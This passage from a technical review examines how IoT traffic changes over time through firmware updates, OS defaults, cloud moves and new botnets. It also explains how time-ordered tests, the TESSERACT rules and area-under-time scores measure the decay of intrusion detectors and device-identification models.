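| Average score above or below 0.5, mean of ten runs | 99.79% | 35.31% |
| Hedges' g, mean of ten runs | 91.67% | 71.25% |
| Hedges' g, best run | 95.83% | 84.38% |

The best run overstates the performance an operator could expect, since the operator would not know in advance which of the ten networks would do best. The test set was also small. In each of the ten runs, the Hedges' g result for changed versions is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests eight devices over four days, so 84.38% would be 27 correct out of 32. At the average error rate for unchanged versions, a home with 12 devices would get about one false update report a day.

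The updates differed widely in their effect. When a TP-Link HS110 plug went from version 1.0.10 to 1.2.6, g reached 66.8. Its encrypted messages to the server shrank from 172 bytes to 130, the packet recorder labelled them TLS 1.2 rather than TLS 1.0, and the plug began sending a new kind of UDP message on the local network. For a LIFX A19 bulb, g was only 0.53, and most of that change came from the bulb no longer pinging the router. A Tapo L530e bulb exchanged packets of the same sizes before and after its update, which all ten networks missed. According to Andrews and colleagues, no method based on flow statistics could have detected it.

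The design does not separate the effect of a version change from the passage of time, because every day with new firmware came after every day with the old firmware, and no identical device stayed on the old version for comparison. Ordinary variation could be large. A set of Nanoleaf light panels reached a g of 1.67 on a day when its firmware had not changed, three times the value for the LIFX update. The researchers also note that some differences may come from the restart after an update and not from the new code. The HS110's new local messages could partly reflect a change in the network around the plug, because its local network addresses belong to a different range in the later recording.

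The experiment is good evidence that a firmware update can change a device's traffic drastically or not visibly at all, and that the version number alone does not predict which. It is weaker evidence for how often traffic changes because of an update rather than because a few more days have passed.

### Operating-system defaults

The network stack is the part of an operating system that splits data into packets and decides when to send them. Its default settings change between releases, which can alter a flow even if the application stays the same.

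One such setting is the number of packets a sender may transmit before it receives the first acknowledgement. Linux, which many IoT devices run, raised this number from about three to ten in 2011. A device built on an older version gets the change only when its vendor adopts a newer one, which may be many years later. Suppose a camera sends a ten-packet message to a server with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds. With the old setting it sends three packets, waits, sends six more, waits again and sends the last one. With the new setting it sends all ten at once. The standard deviation of the gaps between packets falls from about 42 milliseconds to almost zero, although the message is identical. Azizi and colleagues used this statistic, computed over the first ten non-empty packets, as a feature.

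Phones and computers matter too, because they share the network and supply much of its benign traffic. Sivanathan used counts of DNS queries, the requests that translate a domain name into an IP address, to tell IoT devices from other machines. IoT devices mostly sent fewer than 100 queries an hour, while phones and computers sent 10 to 3,000. The counts included only unencrypted queries to port 53. Since Android 9, released in 2018, Android phones have encrypted their queries by default if the network's DNS server supports it. A phone that encrypts its queries would appear to send none, so on this feature it would resemble an IoT device such as a light bulb.

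These two effects follow from the protocol rules, but showing how common they are would require measurements on real networks. Operators can easily check for them by comparing traffic recordings from before and after a known operating-system update.

### Cloud services that move

Most home devices depend on servers that their vendor rents from a cloud provider. Mazhar and Shafiq (2020), in *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild*, recorded traffic in 220 American homes over 19 days in February 2018. Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS accounted for 60 to 90% of the traffic of smart TVs, speakers, voice assistants and home automation devices. A change at one provider can therefore affect many makes of device at once.

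IP addresses go out of date fastest. *It Is Not Where You Are, It Is Where You Are Registered* (2022) tracked the servers that an Amazon Echo Plus contacted. No new domain names appeared after the first day, but new IP addresses kept appearing, because cloud providers give the same service new addresses. A detector that has learned specific addresses as normal will soon encounter unfamiliar ones, even if neither the device nor its vendor has changed anything. Domain names are a much more stable feature for a device like this.

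Some devices have no fixed set of destinations. *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (2019) concerns Manufacturer Usage Descriptions, files in which a vendor lists the connections its device needs. A Blipcare blood-pressure monitor contacted a single domain on a single port. One camera, by contrast, used a service that connected it to arbitrary addresses and ports, so its manufacturer could not have listed these in advance. An unfamiliar destination is therefore a strong warning sign for the monitor but a weak one for the camera.

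A device's firmware and the servers it contacts can change independently. When Jin and colleagues updated ten devices, the destinations hardly changed, though they limit this finding to the short term because they did not follow the devices for months. Servers can also change while the firmware stays the same. The server chooses the cipher suite from the list the device offers, so a vendor can alter packet sizes by reconfiguring its servers. Moving a service to a more distant data centre would lengthen the time between packets.

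A temporary failure can look like drift. Sivanathan recorded several periods in which a Triby speaker's traffic stopped matching its usual pattern. A server that the speaker normally stayed connected to was rejecting its connections, while the speaker's other services worked as before. The traffic returned to normal once the server was working normally again.

This overlap between causes makes drift hard to explain from flow records alone. Azizi and colleagues compared misidentified flows with the traffic patterns their model had learned for the device it wrongly predicted. From late 2022, the model misclassified a Wansview camera as an Apple HomePod. The camera's largest payload and first non-empty packet were unusual sizes for a HomePod. Later the model also misclassified the camera as an Amazon Echo Dot, and the byte totals were unusual for that device. When it misclassified a Sony speaker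 as a HomePod, only the variation in packet timing was unusual.

These comparisons show how each flow differed from the traffic of the device that the model named, not from its own device's earlier traffic. The researchers list firmware updates among the causes of such changes but did not test this. Either a new TLS library or a new server configuration could change packet sizes, so an operator needs release notes or DNS logs to tell which one did.

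### New devices and new habits

A device model that appeared after the capture has no examples in the training data. Small captures lacked many device models even when they were new. Mazhar and Shafiq found 66 types of smart home device among 240 devices in 2018, so a dataset with nine devices, such as N-BaIoT, could cover only a small part of the devices in a real neighbourhood.

The effect of a new device on a network's traffic depends on how much the device communicates. In the recordings by Jin and colleagues, the average plug contacted fewer than three servers, while a group of four devices that included a television, a smart mirror and a pet feeder averaged more than 40 each. Adding a television can change a network's total number of destinations and bytes, but adding another plug may barely affect them. An anomaly detector that has a separate model for each device, as in N-BaIoT, has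 no baseline for a new device until someone records its normal behaviour.

People's habits can change traffic without any new hardware or software. Sivanathan measured how much data an Amazon Echo received from the Internet in two-minute windows. In 75% of idle windows it received 0.5 to 1 kilobyte, while windows in which someone was using it peaked at around 70 kilobytes. A household that starts asking its speaker for the weather every hour changes the distribution of its traffic, P(x), even though the speaker responds to each question as before.

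Traffic also depends on the phase of a device's life. Jin and colleagues separated setup, idle time, use and removal, and found that 70% of plug traffic was encrypted during setup but only 32% when the plugs were idle. A laboratory capture with many installations and few quiet weeks will therefore differ from home traffic even on the day it is recorded. When the detector is first deployed, this difference can easily be mistaken for an effect of ageing data.

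### Attack tools

The old captures contain the malware of their time, such as Mirai and BASHLITE (also called Gafgyt). Mirai typically spread by scanning the Internet for devices with default passwords, and its operators used the infected devices to flood targets with traffic. Both activities are easy to recognise in flow records, because scans produce many short connections to different addresses and floods produce extreme packet rates.

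Botnets still launch floods. Microsoft reported an attack on 24 October 2025 that reached 15.72 terabits per second and came from more than 500,000 addresses. It attributed the attack to Aisuru, a botnet of routers and cameras that it classed with Mirai. On average, each address sent about 31 megabits per second, far more than a smart plug or light bulb needs. An old detector has a reasonable chance of noticing such a flood if it has not learned the exact packet sizes of older attack tools.

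Criminals have also found less conspicuous uses for infected devices. In June 2025 the FBI warned about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet that included TV streaming boxes, digital projectors and picture frames, some of which were infected before they were sold. Its operators sold access to the owners' home internet connections as residential proxies, which let customers route their traffic through someone else's house. In January 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that another botnet, Kimwolf, had spread through residential proxy networks and infected more than two million devices, many of them Android TV boxes. Attackers do not need to guess the password of a device infected before its sale, so a detector trained to recognise password guessing would have nothing to find.

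A proxy makes ordinary-looking connections to websites, one after another, with no unusual packet rate, but it changes the device's balance of uploads and downloads. In the homes that Mazhar and Shafiq studied, the average smart TV downloaded 3.53 gigabytes a day and uploaded 0.06. If it also relayed one gigabyte of web pages to a stranger, its daily upload would rise to 1.06 gigabytes. A detector that judges every flow separately could miss this because each flow may be normal on its own, whereas daily totals per device would reveal it.

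The device's normal behaviour affects detection too. Sivanathan built a separate anomaly detector for each of ten devices and tested them with attacks that lasted about ten minutes. The detectors caught 86.2% of UDP floods on average, but the one for a Belkin motion sensor caught only 3% of the floods launched from its local network. The sensor regularly exchanges messages with an app on that network, so local attack traffic did not look very unusual. By the same logic, malware that relays web traffic should be easier to find on a blood-pressure monitor than on a television. Sivanathan's experiment did not test the effect of ageing.

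An attack can also resemble a firmware update. When Sivanathan used a Belkin switch in a reflection attack, the device-identification model labelled it a Netatmo camera, with confidence below 70%. The HP printer had also been mislabelled with reduced confidence after its legitimate upgrade. The switch's label returned to normal when the attack ended after ten minutes, while the printer's change lasted. But a proxy that stays active for months could also cause a lasting change in a device's traffic, so such a change is not enough to conclude that the vendor has updated the device.

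## Testing a detector only on traffic later than its training data

A list of what has changed since the capture suggests where a detector may fail, but a test is needed to show whether it does. The test should resemble the detector's real work, which is to judge traffic that did not exist when it was trained. A time-ordered split does this by making all test traffic later than all training traffic. Many published scores instead come from a random split, which ignores when flows occurred and tends to overstate the detector's performance.

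### Why random splits give high scores

Suppose a bot floods a server for ten minutes during a capture and produces 10,000 flows. One program with one set of options generated them all, so their sizes and timing are almost identical. A random 80/20 split puts about 8,000 of these flows in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. For 96% of those test flows, at least one of the two neighbouring flows in time is in the training set. A model that has only memorised this flood will score almost perfectly on them, so the score is no evidence that it would recognise a flood from another tool.

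A random split also puts some flows from nearly every attack into the training set, so the test contains few or no attacks that are new to the detector. The detector will eventually face new attacks once it is deployed.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the first effect on an IoT attack dataset that consists largely of 126 separate recordings. They used LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Recall on attacks was up to 14 percentage points higher with a random split of flows than with a split that kept each recording entirely on one side. The stricter split assigned recordings at random, so it did not test the model on later traffic. For classifying ordinary traffic rather than detecting attacks, *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports a gain of 3.5% or more from random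 splitting over a time-based split.

### How to run a time-ordered test

1. Sort the flows by start time and choose a cut date. Train on flows that ended before it and test on flows that started after it.
2. If the model reads several consecutive flows at once, let no group of flows cross the cut.
3. Reserve the last part of the training period for validation, and choose the model's settings and alarm threshold there.
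4. Fit every scaler, feature selection and other data-dependent step on the training period alone, then apply it unchanged to later traffic.
5. Freeze the model and test it on each later week or month separately.
6. For each test period, report the false-positive rate, the recall for each attack, the number of flows, and the attacks that the training period lacks.
7. Repeat the test with other cut dates, and run a random split of the same data for comparison.

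Step 2 matters for models that use sliding windows. If each window contains 20 flows and the next window starts five flows later, the two windows share 15 flows, so a cut between them leaves those flows on both sides. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this by starting each window where the last one ended.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because many programs scale the whole dataset before they split it. Min–max scaling, for example, replaces each value x with (x − min) / (max − min). Suppose the largest flow in the training period is 10 kilobytes, and a later flood contains flows of 1 megabyte. Scaling with the maximum of the whole dataset puts all training values below about 0.01, which prepares the model for a range that was unknown during the training period. Scaling with the training maximum gives the later flows a value of about 100, which the model has to handle as it would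 in service.

Choosing features using the whole dataset does more harm, because it favours features that separate the later attacks from benign traffic. Principal component analysis (PCA), which combines many features into fewer, has a similar problem. *REFINE* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2026) warns that applying PCA to the full dataset leaks information from future test records into training. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists setting alarm thresholds on test data as another fault that a chronological split does not fix.

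### The TESSERACT rules and the area under time

The best-known rules for such tests come from research on Android malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-examined two published classifiers on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data after training on the rest, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. They scored 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

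They set three rules for a sound test:

- Every training object must be strictly earlier than every test object.
- Within each test period, the benign and malicious objects must come from the same span of time.
- The share of malicious objects in the test set must be close to their share in real use. The share in the training set may differ.

IoT datasets often break the second rule. In the data that Roy and Minu used, the dedicated benign traffic came first and each type of attack followed in its own period, so the date alone largely indicates the class of the traffic. When they added six absolute timestamps to 55 features of flow behaviour, LightGBM's macro-F1 rose from 92.6% to 99.3% because the model had learned when the attacks took place, even though the test recordings were new to it.

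The third rule is just as hard to meet. In *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift*, Jardim Neto and Marcondes trained four models on a version of CICIoT2023 in which 97.7% of flows were attacks. That version had no timestamps, so they could only split it at random. The models' F1 scores on the attack class ranged from 0.989 to 0.997, while a program that flagged every flow as an attack would have scored 0.988.

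Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a single score for performance over time, the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the F1 score, or another measure, in the k-th of N test periods, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. For a detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the pair averages are 0.925, 0.85 and 0.75, so the AUT is about 0.84. A detector with a perfect F1 score every month would have an AUT of 1.

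The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.84, so a report should always give the monthly figures alongside AUT. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) pairs AUT with the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. The slope is about −9 points per month for the original series and +9 for the reversed one. The choice of model can also depend on how long it must stay in use. In the Android test, a deep neural network had an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months, compared with 0.58 for the better of the two older classifiers, but the older one did better in the first few months.

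F1, like precision, depends on how many attacks each month contains. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of 100,000 benign flows has an F1 of 0.15 in a month with 10 malicious flows and 0.90 in a month with 1,000. Computing AUT separately for recall and the false-positive rate avoids this problem, though recall remains noisy in months with few attacks.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) shows that malware classifiers can perform very differently depending on where the time split falls, an effect it names "Temporal Luck". It proposes training and testing over several successive periods and averaging the AUT scores.

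### Three ways of splitting the same ten days

An experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the office and cloud dataset without IoT devices, shows how much the split alone can matter. For *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a preprint of June 2026, the author cleaned the data to 875,951 flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 malicious. The author then trained three models with the same settings under three splits, each with 60% of the flows for training:

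- The random split keeps the same mix of classes on both sides and ignores time.
- The class-stratified time split puts the earliest 60% of each class into training and the latest 40% into the test.
- The plain chronological cut sorts all flows by time and divides them once, whatever their class.

The table gives the macro-F1 of each model. The multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network.

| Model | Random | Time split within each class | Plain chronological cut |
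|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| LightGBM | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 |

The random forest's MCC also fell, from 0.907 and 0.891 under the first two splits to 0.026 under the third. Resampling the test flows 1,000 times gave a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.80 for the gap in macro-F1 between the random split and the plain cut, so chance variation in the test flows cannot explain the gap.

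Gradual change cannot explain the low score under the plain cut either. If the classes had changed slowly, the time split within each class would also have lowered the scores, but the two tree models lost at most 0.02 and the neural network's score rose slightly. Only the plain cut kept seven attack families out of training, and recall on those families was zero. The random forest still recognised only benign traffic, and it mislabelled many attacks as benign. Its F1 was about 0.32 for benign traffic and zero for the other 14 classes, which averages to 0.021.

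The experiment has some weaknesses, though they don't change this conclusion. Benign flows make up only 18% of the cleaned data, far below their share on a real network. The preprint lists SSH password guessing among the attacks after the cut, but the dataset's published schedule puts that attack on the first day, so some of the time order may be wrong. The author also trained a model on shuffled labels and took its chance-level score as proof that nothing leaked. But this test would not reveal near-identical flows on both sides of a split, because shuffling gives the copies random labels too.

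Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, separated the effect of unseen attacks from that of later traffic more directly. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a five-day dataset from an office-type network, and set each model's threshold to flag 1% of benign flows. To test for unseen attacks, Zaro removed one of six attack families from training, measured how much of it the model caught, and repeated this for each family. The table compares a random split with one that trains on the earliest 70% of each attack family and of the benign traffic. Its models include XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence like LightGBM, and a convolutional neural network.

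| Model | Known attacks caught, random split | Known attacks caught, later traffic | Left-out families caught, random split | Left-out families caught, later traffic | False-positive rate, later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 1.4% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% | 1.6% |

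Leaving out a family reduced recall far more than moving to later traffic did. But false alarms increased on the later traffic within a single working week. The cause could be the day of the week rather than ageing, since the dataset's first and last flows come from different days.

### Time-ordered tests on IoT-23 and TON_IoT

Lyon and colleagues tested four models on attack detection in IoT-23, first with five-fold cross-validation and then by training on earlier months and testing on later ones. In cross-validation, the random forest and LightGBM separated malicious from benign flows with F1 scores of 0.9981 and 0.9982. In the time-ordered test, all four models did well in the first months and declined later, more steeply when they had to name the type of malicious activity. The random forest was the most stable. The paper plots the monthly scores without stating their values, so it is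 better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

The decline in this test is hard to attribute to age. The data cover nine separate months, with nothing between March 2019 and September 2019. In the first three months, malicious flows are labelled only "malicious", while later months have labels such as command-and-control, port scan and denial of service. A model trained on the early months cannot produce the later labels, so part of the decline in label prediction comes from the change in labelling.

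The researchers also tuned the models' settings by cross-validation on data from the whole period and reused those settings for the monthly test. Information from the later months therefore influenced the models, which probably made the decline look smaller. Retuning the settings on the earlier months each time would have been better.

A fuller comparison is available for TON_IoT. In *Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction for IoT Intrusion Detection Under Temporal Evaluation*, Abdessamad and Tazi (2026) removed duplicates, leaving 449,972 flows, and split them 80/20 in the same three ways as in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 experiment. Their copy of the dataset had timestamps, so the uncertain row order of the curated file did not matter. They fitted the scaling and the PCA on the training part only. The table shows the macro-F1 of a decision tree that used 47 PCA components.

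| Split | Attack or benign | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.15% | 93.14% |
| Time split within each class | 95.56% | 85.85% |
| Plain chronological cut | 73.69% | 14.26% |

The plain cut left backdoors, ransomware and man-in-the-middle attacks out of training, and these made up 45.6% of the test flows. A ten-class model could therefore label at most 54.4% of the test set correctly. The tree's accuracy was 48.6%, so it correctly labelled about 89% of the flows it could have got right. Macro-F1 is even more sensitive to the missing classes, because only two of the five classes in the test set also appeared in training. A model that made no mistakes on those two classes could still not have scored above one third.

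The two-class column is more relevant to an operator, since a detector that mistakes ransomware for a flood still raises an alarm. The tree's two-class score fell by 25 points, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the model. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a flow by its most similar training flows, reached 93.08% under the plain cut with the same 47 components. It was the best method in none of the ten two-class comparisons under the random split but in six of ten under the plain cut, so choosing a model by its random-split score would often have led to the wrong choice.

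The relative effect of the two causes also depended on the number of PCA components. With nine components, the tree lost 17 points between the random split and the time split within each class, and another 11 when tested on unseen attacks. With 47 components, it lost under 4 points in the first step and nearly 22 in the second. The finding that later traffic of known classes does little harm therefore doesn't hold for every feature set, even within one dataset.

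### The attack schedule objection

A critic can fairly object that a chronological split measures the attack schedule rather than the ageing of the data. The people who made these datasets chose when to run each attack, and a different order would have left different attacks out of the training data. Abdessamad and Tazi accept this objection for TON_IoT, where each attack class lasted between 93 seconds and 2.4 hours, while the benign traffic spanned 25.7 days.

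Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the order of flows can affect a comparison of detectors. Youssef arranged the same 1.6 million flows from CICIDS2017 by timestamp, then by taking one flow from each capture day in turn, and tested two detectors on the last 15% of each arrangement. Attacks made up 68% of the test flows in the first arrangement and 25% in the second, and the detectors' ranking reversed. On the 78,000 flows that both test sets shared, the same detector was ahead in both arrangements, so the reversal came mainly from which flows the test contained. The ranking also depended on where the timestamp-ordered data was cut. At seven cut points between 60% and 90% of the data, one detector was ahead at three and the other at four.

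The objection is right about the size of the drops. A macro-F1 of 0.02 after a simple split by time through ten days of staged attacks does not predict the score of a detector whose data are a year old. But Zaro left out each attack family in turn and found large average losses for all the models, so the weakness to unseen attacks does not depend on the schedule. Leaving out families tests detection of new attacks better than a single split, because the result does not depend on when each attack happened to be staged.

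Splitting each class by time does not fully answer the objection either. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) points out that such a split stays within each class's own recording, so a model can still exploit that recording's peculiarities. When a 93-second attack is split this way, its training and test flows are at most 93 seconds apart. High scores on this split show that the later part of an attack resembles the earlier part, but they are weak evidence that the attack will look the same next year.

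Testing how a detector ages requires traffic recorded over a long period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however it is split. Costa and colleagues instead create drift by grouping real traffic by similarity and feeding the less familiar groups into a test stream at set times. This shows how a detector responds to a known change, but the experimenter decides the size and timing of that change.

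Multi-year records of real traffic exist for other kinds of network. In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) built a dataset from labelled Internet backbone traffic and found that tree-based models did well on traffic from the period they were trained on but degraded considerably over time. Jardim Neto and Marcondes used samples from this dataset for every year from 2007 to 2024. They trained on all years up to a given date and tested on later ones, refitting the scaling each time. Their version of AUT, which averages the score on held-out traffic from the training period with the score one year later, ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 across the four models.

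These figures reflect more than ageing. The share of anomalous flows in the samples went from 2.1% in 2017 to 86.3% in 2023, and F1 rises and falls with that share. Backbone traffic also differs greatly from the traffic of household cameras and smart plugs.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by using recordings of normal traffic from the network to be protected, because nobody staged them. The operator trains the detector on the recordings up to a certain date, then runs it on each later month. The share of flows it flags each month is a false-positive rate that follows changes in the network, provided that the recordings contain no traffic from infected devices. Measuring recall on new attacks requires a separate test, such as leaving one attack family out of the training data at a time.

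## Estimating how fast performance falls after training

A time-ordered test with a single cut-off date shows whether a model does worse on later traffic, but not how quickly its performance falls. To measure the rate, researchers leave a model unchanged, test it on successive later periods and plot its score against the age of the training data. The longest such records for IoT networks are for device identification. The longest for attack detection come from an Internet backbone link and a university's decoy computers, so the operator of an IoT intrusion detector has to draw on both kinds of record.

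### Building a performance curve

Suppose the training traffic ends on 31 December. The model's score on the first week of January is the first point of the curve, the score on the second week is the next, and so on. If f(0) is the score on held-out traffic from the training period, and f(d) is the score d weeks after that period ended, the loss is

L(d) = f(0) − f(d).

An inflated f(0) makes every later loss look larger. Many researchers take f(0) from a random split, so part of the apparent loss in the first week comes from the switch to a stricter test. Holding out the last days of the training period gives a fairer f(0).

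Short test windows show sudden changes, but they contain few attacks. If a week contains 20 separate attacks and the detector's true recall is 90%, the measured recall could easily be anywhere from 75% to 100%. With 1,000 attacks, it would usually be between 88% and 92%. The number of flows is a poor guide to how precise the estimate is, because the thousands of flows from one flood count as little more than one attack.

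One training period yields only one curve, and that period may have been unusual. Jardim Neto and Marcondes therefore trained on backbone traffic up to each successive year and took the median score at each model age. Their 18 yearly samples allow 17 tests at an age of one year but only 13 at five years, so the medians at older ages come from fewer training cutoffs and exclude the most recent ones.

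Some test weeks are harder than others for any model, so a second model, retrained each week on the latest labelled traffic, serves as a reference. The gap in performance between this model and the frozen one is the loss that retraining could recover.

### Six identification models over 27 weeks

In *Revisiting IoT Device Identification*, Kolcun, Popescu and colleagues (2021) recorded 27 weeks of traffic from 41 devices in a laboratory, including cameras, televisions, smart speakers and a rice cooker. They divided the recording into three nine-week blocks, trained each model on one block and tested it on every week of the recording. The table gives the average difference in F1 between the weeks inside and outside the training block.

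| Input to the model | Model | Loss in F1, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of one hour of traffic, with domain names, ports and cipher suites | Naive Bayes followed by a random forest | 18 |
| First 250 bytes of each of a flow's first ten packets | Convolutional network | 21 |
| Packet sizes in one second of traffic | Random forest | 12 |
| Packet sizes in one second of traffic | Decision tree | 13 |
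| Flow records | Random forest | 20 |
| Flow records | Fully connected neural network | 21 |

The test weeks outside a training block were on average about eight weeks from the nearest training week, and some scores fell by up to 40 points. These losses probably overstate the effect of age, because the researchers scored each week as a whole, and the weeks inside the training block included the flows the model had trained on. The random forests for flow records took up 100 to 150 gigabytes, enough to memorise a great deal of detail, so their high scores inside the block are weak evidence of how well they had learned each device's general behaviour.

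The models also did worse on traffic from before their training block. A model trained on the last nine weeks lost more accuracy the older the test traffic was. A model trained only on the newest traffic may therefore fail on a camera that still runs last year's firmware.

The curves suggest that the traffic changed in particular weeks. In the last nine weeks, the scores of the models trained on the first and second blocks rose and fell almost in parallel, whatever their features or algorithm. Most models' scores dropped suddenly in week 2 unless that week was in their training data, but the convolutional network's F1 fell below 40% even though it had trained on that week. Kolcun and colleagues did not find the cause of these changes. They installed no updates that needed confirmation in an app, but some devices may have updated themselves.

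Their devices were mostly idle, and the dataset excluded phones and laptops. The researchers expect models to degrade faster in homes, where people use devices more and in more varied ways. This is plausible, but home training data would also include more of that variety, and the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

The choice of features can considerably change how much accuracy a model loses after training. Aqil (2024), in *Improved temporal IoT device identification using robust statistical features*, trained a model on one week of traffic from five devices and tested it on the next five weeks. With seven statistics of payload length as features, accuracy fell by 10.81 points, compared with 20.94 for a method from Kolcun and colleagues on the same data. On a public dataset with 23 IoT devices, Kolcun's method lost less than Aqil's, 4.4 points against 6.8, but its accuracy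 fell as low as 78.37%, while Aqil's stayed at 83%. A report should therefore give the score itself alongside the loss, because the worse model can lose less. Aqil chose the seven features before dividing the data into weeks, so the later weeks may have influenced the choice.

### A frozen identification model over two years

Azizi and colleagues followed an identification model for much longer. They trained a random forest on traffic that 21 types of device produced in a laboratory from October to December 2021, then tested it, unchanged, on every week of 2022 and 2023, a total of 3.38 million flows. All the flows used port 443, which normally carries HTTPS. The model's macro-F1 was 0.974 on a random 30% of the flows from the training months.

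The weekly average score began to decline around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in the second half of 2023. Among the device types in this average, recall held steady for six, including the Philips Hue Bridge. It declined for eleven, including the Google Nest Mini, and fell but later recovered for the other four.

One of the four was a JVCKENWOOD smart home hub. The model recognised it well until 25 February 2023, poorly until 5 August, and then well again. The hub's traffic after August showed patterns absent from the training data, but it lay in the region that the model had assigned to the hub. In the APNIC test, by contrast, one device recovered because its payload sizes moved back towards their old distribution. An operator cannot count on either kind of recovery.

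Macro-F1 can hide such differences. With 21 device types, a complete failure on one lowers the average by only about five points, and a slight decline in all 21 could have the same effect. A separate curve for each device type shows which has happened.

Individual devices can also change abruptly. The F1 score for the Nest Mini dropped from 0.938 to 0.446 in one week at the end of July 2022, even in a version of the model updated with selected new flows. When the researchers instead retrained the model every week on all the new traffic with correct labels, the decline almost disappeared and recall became steady for every device type. The devices had therefore remained distinguishable, but the frozen model's rules had gone out of date. Full retraining required labelling about 33,000 flows a week, which is impractical for most operators.

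These identification curves do not give the lifetime of an intrusion detector, because the same curve is compatible with different detector error rates. When the Nest Mini's traffic changes, a detector that still treats it as benign makes no error, while one that mistakes it for an attack raises false alarms.

### Ten years of backbone traffic

The MAWIFlow benchmark supplies longer records of anomaly detection. Its traffic comes from a link between Japan and the United States and is not specific to IoT devices. In their 2025 preprint, Schraven and colleagues sampled about three million flows from each of January 2011, January 2016 and January 2021, then trained models on the older samples and tested them on the 2021 sample. The table shows the AUC. The CNN-BiLSTM is a neural network that combines convolutional layers with layers that read a sequence in both directions.

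| Model | Trained on 2021 | Trained on 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.89 | 0.79 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the random forest had lost most of its ability to rank flows. The preprint also reports an AUC of 0.55 for the random forest and attributes it to training on 2021 data. That year must be a mistake, since the model trained on 2021 data scored 0.90, and the context points to 2016. If the year was 2016, five-year-old data produced a worse detector than ten-year-old data. With only three sample dates, the experiment cannot show whether the loss built up gradually or happened within a few months.

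Schraven and colleagues published a revised version at a conference in March 2026, using traffic from every year between 2007 and 2024 and chronological splits. All models again performed substantially worse on future years. Training on two or three years of traffic gave the best balance between initial accuracy and later robustness, so adding older data does not always help. The neural network's advantage was also less clear. Jardim Neto and Marcondes quote the conference paper's scores for models trained on all previous years, averaged over the first year after training. XGBoost scored 0.752 and the CNN-BiLSTM 0.732.

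Jardim Neto and Marcondes' own results show how the decline continued in later years. They report AUT, the average height of the F1 curve, over the first one, three and five years after training. If these averages are A₁, A₃ and A₅, the average height is (3A₃ − A₁)/2 between years 1 and 3 and (5A₅ − 3A₃)/2 between years 3 and 5. The table gives the results. The transformer is a small neural network that takes 16 consecutive flows as input.

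| Model | First year | Years 1 to 3 | Years 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The transformer led throughout, but its F1 advantage over XGBoost shrank from 0.19 to about 0.03. XGBoost started below the CNN-BiLSTM and overtook it after the third year. The best model therefore depends partly on how long the operator plans to leave it unchanged. The changing share of anomalous flows affects F1 at every age, so the shape of these curves is only approximate.

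The labels are another weakness of all MAWIFlow results. They come from MAWILab, which ran four automatic anomaly detectors on the backbone traffic, each with three settings. One program grouped alarms that covered the same traffic, and another accepted or rejected each group. MAWILab treats traffic that set off no alarm as benign. The preprint counted every group as anomalous, including the rejected ones.

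A model's score on this benchmark therefore measures its agreement with older detectors, and the score can fall because those detectors behave differently as well as because the attacks have changed. The number of labelled anomalies has declined in recent years, and the maintainers stopped making recordings in December 2024 because their quality was falling.

### Large losses within three weeks

A detector trained on very little traffic can decline much faster. In *FlowXpert*, Zha, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an attack detector on one day of traffic from MAWI, the archive that MAWILab labels. Despite the paper's IoT title, this is backbone traffic. They ran the experiment twice, starting on 1 March 2021 and 3 June 2023, and tested each detector on three later days about a week apart. The day 0 scores come from a random split of the training day. The false-positive rates are 100% minus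 the reported recall on benign traffic.

| Days after training | False-positive rate, 2021 | Recall on attacks, 2021 | False-positive rate, 2023 | Recall on attacks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 94.3% | 0.7% | 96.1% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 43.7% | 11.0% | 69.3% |
| 14 or 15 | 12.8% | 47.1% | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| 21 or 22 | 37.8% | 47.9% | 15.6% | 9.3% |

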